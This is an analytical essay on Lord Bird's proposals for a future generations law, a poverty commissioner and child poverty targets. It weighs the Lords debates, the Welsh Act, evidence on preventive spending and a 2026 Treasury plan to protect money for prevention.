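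Bird called the targets in his amendment a "small, insignificant thing to ask for" and said that ending poverty would also take houses, training for parents and a government that coordinated its efforts. He wanted somebody other than ministers "measuring their homework", but his amendment left the annual report to the Secretary of State and contained no penalty for failure. The minister preferred annual reports under the government's child poverty strategy to targets in law.

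### A commissioner instead of a ministry

An outside examiner is closer to the commissioner Bird proposed in November 2026 to take charge of preventing poverty. No text of the bill had been found by early December, so the commissioner's exact powers are unknown.

British commissioners usually investigate, advise and publish reports. The commission in Bird's 2021 bill could also demand information and go to court, but could not give anyone financial help. A secretary of state sits in cabinet, can bring government bills to Parliament and can negotiate with the Treasury for money. A commissioner has more freedom to criticise the government and may stay in office after the ministers who appointed them have left.

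A commissioner is also much cheaper than a ministry, which would need its own ministers and probably hundreds of officials. In his notes to the 2021 bill, Bird put the cost of the commission at about £2 million a year. He based this on the budget of the Social Mobility Commission, a government advisory body, and on the £1.48 million the Welsh commissioner's office received in 2018–19. The joint committee would have cost another £486,000 and the citizens' panel up to £107,500, for a total of about £2.6 million. He gave no figure for the extra work that public bodies would have to do.

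The low cost may make the idea easier for a government to accept, but a commissioner of the usual kind would not be in charge of preventing poverty. The eight departments would keep their budgets and could reject the commissioner's advice. To take charge, the commissioner would need power over their spending, which would make it hard for Parliament to hold ministers responsible for how their departments used the money.

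## The case against Bird's remedies, and the evidence

Thirty-six peers spoke on the Future Generations Bill in June 2021 and very few opposed it, according to Parallel Parliament. The outright opponents were all Conservatives, but some of the bill's supporters doubted that the mechanisms it proposed would work. Ministers declined to back the bill in 2020 and 2021, and a Labour government has since rejected the binding child poverty targets Bird proposed.

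### Voters and future parliaments

Lord Moylan told the House that Bird's bill was bad and "avowedly anti-democratic". Its explanatory notes include an essay on why democracies neglect the future, and Moylan imagined people in Peking reading it with amusement. He thought the bill would set up machinery to stop people from voting effectively for what they want.

Lord Shipley, a Liberal Democrat, replied that the bill would help people understand how today's decisions affect later generations. He has a point about the 25-year forecast, which takes no choice away from voters. But Moylan's objection is serious where a court could overturn an elected council's decision, because voters would then lose a choice.

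Moylan also argued that earlier generations had built sewers, roads and bridges without any such law. Private investors had built the railways, he said, in the hope that trains would still be running a century later. Bird answered that the railways "ran into the sand in 1936", when Stanley Baldwin had to nationalise them. In fact, Clement Attlee's government nationalised them in 1948. Bird could have answered better with Moylan's own example of sewers. They show that democracies can build for the long term, but Parliament did not authorise London's main sewers until 1858, after the stench of the Thames had become unbearable inside its own building.

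Lord Lilley objected to bills that try to bind future parliaments. He called them futile, because no Parliament can bind the next, and wrong, because later parliaments should act on the evidence and values of their own time. He is right about the constitution, but a law that a later Parliament can repeal with an ordinary vote hardly binds it. The Child Poverty Act 2010 set binding targets for 2020, and a Conservative government repealed them in 2016. Such laws can make it more embarrassing to change course, but that did not prevent the 2016 repeal.

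Lilley also argued that climate policy keeps poor countries poor today for the benefit of descendants who will be far richer. By his reading of the economist Nicholas Stern, people in developing countries will be six times richer in a century even if nobody acts on climate change. But Lord Whitty had argued in 2020 that growth alone would not give later generations the means to deal with a damaged climate and lost species. The dispute matters less for Bird's main concern, because a child who loses their home is likely to be among the poorer adults of the next generation, so preventing the eviction does not take from the poor to give to the rich.

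Lord Flight doubted that governments could plan for the biggest events, and said nobody had forecast Covid. Lord Bourne, a Conservative who supported the bill, pointed out that the government had held a pandemic flu exercise in October 2016. The exercise revealed a shortage of ventilators, but nobody acted. This is a good reply to Flight, but it also raises a problem for Bird. Officials already had the warning, so another forecasting report would have helped only if it had forced someone to spend money.

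### Why ministers refused the bill

Lord True, who answered for the government in both debates, agreed with Bird's aims. He mainly objected in 2021 that a commission with legal powers, whose members served for seven years, "may embed a particular view of the future". He said that people disagree about the future and that Parliament exists for them to argue about it. He gave the example of coal. As a boy in Nottinghamshire, he warmed his clothes in front of a coal gas fire before school, and the Clean Air Acts ended that way of life for the sake of later generations.

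Lord Howarth, a Labour peer sympathetic to the bill, made a similar point in the 2020 debate (also in Parallel Parliament), saying that even with good evidence and good intentions, people disagree about which policies are enlightened. He asked who would hold such a powerful commissioner to account. Bird's 2021 version partly addresses this, since elected ministers would set the national goals, but the commission would still choose which public bodies to investigate and which to take to court.

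True also feared that a commission would let departments "off the hook", because they could leave the thinking to someone else. This is one of his weaker points, because the bill would have made each department set its own objectives and put one of its ministers in charge of promoting them.

Finally, True said that the Green Book already tells officials to consider the wider social value of public spending, so a new body was unnecessary. Bourne countered this well by pointing out that two senior civil servants had told a Lords committee that same week that successive governments had always been committed to prevention and long-term planning. He asked why, in that case, the country was in its present situation. But his question is just as hard for Bird to answer, because if officials can comply with the Green Book and change little, they may be able to do the same with a well-being duty.

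Some friendlier peers worried about paperwork. Lord Walney, who had once dismissed well-being as a policy aim but now supported it, warned that impact assessments often burden public bodies without improving results. Lord Aberdare, a trustee of the National Library of Wales, noted in 2020 that the Welsh Act covered 44 bodies, whereas Bird wanted to cover every public body in the UK, and companies too. He recommended starting small. Bird responded good-naturedly, describing his bill as "a menu" from which the government might not take everything.

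### How the wording could do harm

The bill might also obstruct projects that later generations would want. Public bodies would have to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own". Suppose a new railway would destroy a small wood. On a strict reading, losing the wood compromises something that later generations need, however many of them use the trains. The bill softens this by requiring a body only to act in a way that "seeks to ensure" the result, but it does not plainly say that the body may weigh gains against losses.

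Opponents of the railway could exploit the doubt in court. Even if they lost, the delay would add to the cost, and investors would have to allow for the same risk in future projects. Judges are good at deciding whether a council followed the correct procedure, but they have no particular skill in comparing the value of a wood with that of a railway over several decades.

In the bill's defence, it lets ministers choose the goals. A government that wanted more railways could make that a national goal and use the duties against departments that delayed. The bill could still do harm, but adding a sentence that allows public bodies to weigh benefits against costs would remove much of that risk.

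### Targets for child poverty

Ministers refuse Bird's amendment partly because they fear that legal targets favour the easiest cases, but they also cite the government's child poverty strategy. When they published it in December 2025, they expected it to lift about 550,000 children out of poverty by 2030, mostly by removing the two-child limit on benefits. On this view, a target adds little if the government is already spending the money.

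Bird worries that the next government may stop work on child poverty. The repeal of the 2010 targets suggests that a law would offer limited protection, but Scotland, whose 2017 Act he copied, is more encouraging. Its interim target was for no more than 18% of children to be in relative poverty (living on less than 60% of the median household income) in 2023–24. Scotland missed the target, with a rate of 22%, but the UK rate was about 31%. After the Act passed, the Scottish government introduced a weekly payment for children in low-income families. Scotland already had less child poverty than England before 2017, partly because housing is cheaper, so the targets can explain only some of the gap.

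### What the Welsh Act has changed

The Welsh Act came into force in April 2016. It sets seven goals for Wales: prosperity, resilience, better health, greater equality, global responsibility, cohesive communities, and a thriving culture and Welsh language. Public bodies must set objectives that contribute to these goals and follow five "ways of working": thinking long term, preventing problems, integrating their objectives with those of other bodies, collaborating, and involving the people they serve.

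The Future Generations Commissioner can advise a public body, review its work and make recommendations, but cannot block a decision or impose a fine. A body can decline the recommendations on the same grounds as under Bird's bill. The Auditor General for Wales separately examines whether bodies are applying the five ways of working. Baroness Andrews told the Lords in 2020 that the Act gave public bodies permission to "unsettle the status quo", but not really equivalent power.

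People who have worked under the Act mostly speak well of it. Baroness Finlay called it a checklist that had created "an undercurrent of different thinking". Aberdare said the National Library had been sceptical at first, then found the process useful, though the results so far were "relatively modest". Baroness Wilcox, a former leader of Newport council, said local services had used it to agree a five-year plan covering skills, safe places and travel. None of them could compare these results with what the same organisations would have done without the Act.

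The official reviews are less favourable. In 2021 the Senedd's Public Accounts Committee found that short-term funding and a complicated set of local partnerships were holding public bodies back. Audit Wales reported in 2025 that bodies were applying the Act, but that it was not bringing about the system-wide change intended. Nearly a decade after the Act took effect, the bodies that the commissioner's office asked still could not say how much they spent on prevention, the measure Bird cares about most.

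Child poverty in Wales has also stayed at around three in ten children, but this is a less fair test because the UK government controls most benefits.

Lord Thomas thinks the Welsh duties are too weak. He chaired the Commission on Justice in Wales, which examined the Act, and told the Lords in 2021 that the duties might not be specific enough to enforce and that the Act had no proper mechanism for enforcing them. A High Court decision gives him some support. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school closure in Neath Port Talbot, the judge refused permission for the case and described the duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

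Thomas welcomed the role Bird's bill gave the High Court, but True found it hard to see how enforcement would work. Finlay thought the Welsh Act had changed people's thinking even without enforcement. If Thomas is right, the disappointing Welsh record is weaker evidence about Bird's stronger version. But Bird also cannot use Wales as proof that enforceable duties work, because Wales has never tried them.

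### Did the Act stop new roads?

Supporters of the Act most often point to Welsh transport policy. Lord Wigley told the Lords that the Act had made ministers think carefully before spending more on roads. Baroness Bennett called the new freeze on road-building "a practical demonstration" of what such a law can achieve.

The first big decision came in June 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to build a motorway around Newport to relieve the M4. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had argued that the road was contrary to the Act, but the Welsh Government's own lawyers had told the public inquiry that the road was compatible with it. Drakeford's first reason was the cost, which had reached about £1.4 billion. He added that he would have refused anyway because of the environmental damage.

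Ministers then froze new road schemes in June 2021 and, after a review, dropped most of the large ones in 2023. They referred to the Act, but they also had climate targets to meet and little money. A new transport minister was more favourable to road-building in 2024, with the same Act in force.

The Act probably helped ministers who already wanted fewer roads, and it gave Howe a public platform to argue against the motorway. But it did not settle whether to build roads, since the same government used it to defend the motorway and later to justify cancelling other roads. Road policy also changed again when the minister changed, which weakens the claim that the Act had changed it.

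Wigley's other example is weaker. He said the Act had persuaded the Welsh Government to declare a climate emergency in April 2019. But Scotland's First Minister declared one at almost the same time, and the House of Commons did so within days, although neither Scotland nor the UK as a whole had a future generations law.

### When prevention pays for itself

Bird's case depends on prevention being cheaper than emergency help. For homelessness, one of the best tests comes from Chicago, where people at risk of losing their homes could call a hotline and ask for a one-off payment. Money was available on some days and not on others, more or less at random. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, the economists William Evans, James Sullivan and Melanie Wallskog compared people who called when money was available with people who called when it wasn't, using about 4,500 callers from 2010 to 2012.

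About 2.1% of people who called when no money was available entered a homeless shelter within six months, compared with 0.5% of those who called when it was. The payments therefore cut the risk by about three-quarters. Preventing one person from entering a shelter cost around $10,300, and the researchers estimated the benefits at more than $20,000. These results strongly support Bird's campaign against evictions, and the effect appeared within months.

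In the same figures, about 979 of every 1,000 callers who found no money available stayed out of shelters anyway. A prevention scheme has to pay for many people who would never have needed the emergency service, and it will cost more than it saves if it chooses recipients badly. The researchers found that Chicago could have prevented homelessness more cheaply by concentrating aid on the poorest callers.

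Early childhood programmes take much longer to pay back. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, has followed children who grew up near Sure Start centres, which offered health, parenting and childcare services to families with children under five. Because the centres opened at different times in different places, it could compare children who had one nearby with similar children who were too old to benefit or whose area did not have one yet.

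At first Sure Start seemed to add to the NHS's work. More one-year-olds went to hospital, perhaps because their parents had learned to seek help sooner. But by the time children were 11 to 15, the programme was preventing more than 13,000 hospital admissions a year. Poor children who had lived near one of the early centres also scored about three grades higher in total across their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. In 2025 the IFS put the total benefits at about £2 for every £1 spent.

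Much of that £2 is higher lifetime earnings, which go mainly to the children. The Treasury receives only the tax on them, so a programme can be well worth having and still cost the government more than it recovers. The benefits also depend on how the service is funded and run. The gains in exam results came from the early centres, which had bigger budgets and worked closely with local parents. The IFS found no such gains from centres that opened later.

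Sure Start also fits Bird's complaint about the electoral cycle. Spending peaked in 2009–10 at about £2.5 billion in today's prices, and governments then cut it by more than two-thirds. The first IFS results on hospital admissions did not appear until 2019, so ministers who made the cuts saved money at once, before anyone could show them what they were giving up.

In 2008 the American health economists Joshua Cohen, Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein reviewed hundreds of cost-effectiveness estimates and found that fewer than one in five preventive medical measures saved money overall. Many of the others still bought better health at a reasonable price. Bird tends to speak as if prevention always saves money, but the evidence supports the narrower claim that it can do so when the emergency is expensive and officials can identify the people most likely to need help.

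### The Treasury's protected pot for prevention

The Treasury has recently begun to do some of what Bird wanted a new law to achieve. HM Treasury's *Spending Review June 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their investment budgets up to 2029–30, which addresses part of Baroness Bull's complaint about annual settlements. The government also created a £3.25 billion Transformation Fund in 2025. Some of it helps children stay with their families instead of entering care, but it has also paid for civil service redundancies, so it is only partly a fund for prevention.

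In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, went further by promising a protected pot of money for prevention, according to the National Centre for Creative Health's *What the October 2026 Budget means for creative health* (2026). The Institute for Government's *Protecting spending on prevention could be transformational* (2026) adds that he had adopted one of the think tank's main recommendations. Healey gave the promise little prominence, and the opening pages of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) cover borrowing and energy bills without mentioning it.

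The Chancellor's plan builds on a proposal by the think tank Demos and the charity the Health Foundation, described in a joint statement on the Institute for Government's website. The Treasury sets each department separate limits for day-to-day spending and for investment, such as buildings. Departments cannot freely move investment money into daily running costs, which makes it harder to cut a new hospital to cover this winter's pressures. Demos and the Health Foundation proposed a third category, called preventative departmental expenditure limits, or PDEL. The Treasury could then track spending on prevention and stop departments from using that money for other things. The Institute for Government's *Preventative public spending* (2026), a page for an event on how to implement the Chancellor's plan, uses the same name for the category.

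This is close to the report on preventative spending in Bird's 2021 bill, but it would protect the money as well as count it. It needs no commission, no citizens' panel and no new role for the courts. If it works, True's claim that government could manage without new bodies will look much stronger than it did in 2021.

So far it is only a promise. The government will decide over the next year what counts as prevention, and organisations are already asking to be included. The National Centre for Creative Health, which promotes the use of the arts in health care, has urged its supporters to make the case for including their work. They may have a good case, but so will many others, and if the definition expands to include almost everything, the budget will protect very little.

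Money will also be tight. PoliticsHome's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026) reported the day after the Budget that the next spending review, in 2027, would leave some departments with less after inflation. Such a department could relabel existing programmes as prevention. If it instead protects genuine prevention programmes, it will have to cut something else, quite possibly the emergency help that people need now.

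The rest of the Budget was mostly relief. Its £2.6 billion Household Energy Payment will give £100 to each household in England in the lower council tax bands, which in Bird's terms is emergency or coping money. Atas, Bromley and colleagues (2026) argued in *A budget for the winter, not for the decade* that the Budget offered inadequate short-term relief instead of lasting action on social security, housing and inequality. Bird judged the Budget less harshly in his November column, but he still wanted a commissioner.

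The history of Sure Start gives Bird's case some support. The programme grew out of a Treasury-led review in 1998, so ordinary budgeting can produce serious prevention. Its budget was protected for years, but in 2011 the coalition government removed the protection and merged the money into a general grant to councils, which were facing heavy cuts. A future Chancellor could do the same to a new prevention budget without asking Parliament to repeal anything. A commissioner could not stop that, but could publish what spending departments had moved or relabelled. The National Audit Office, which already audits departments' accounts for Parliament, could do much of this too.
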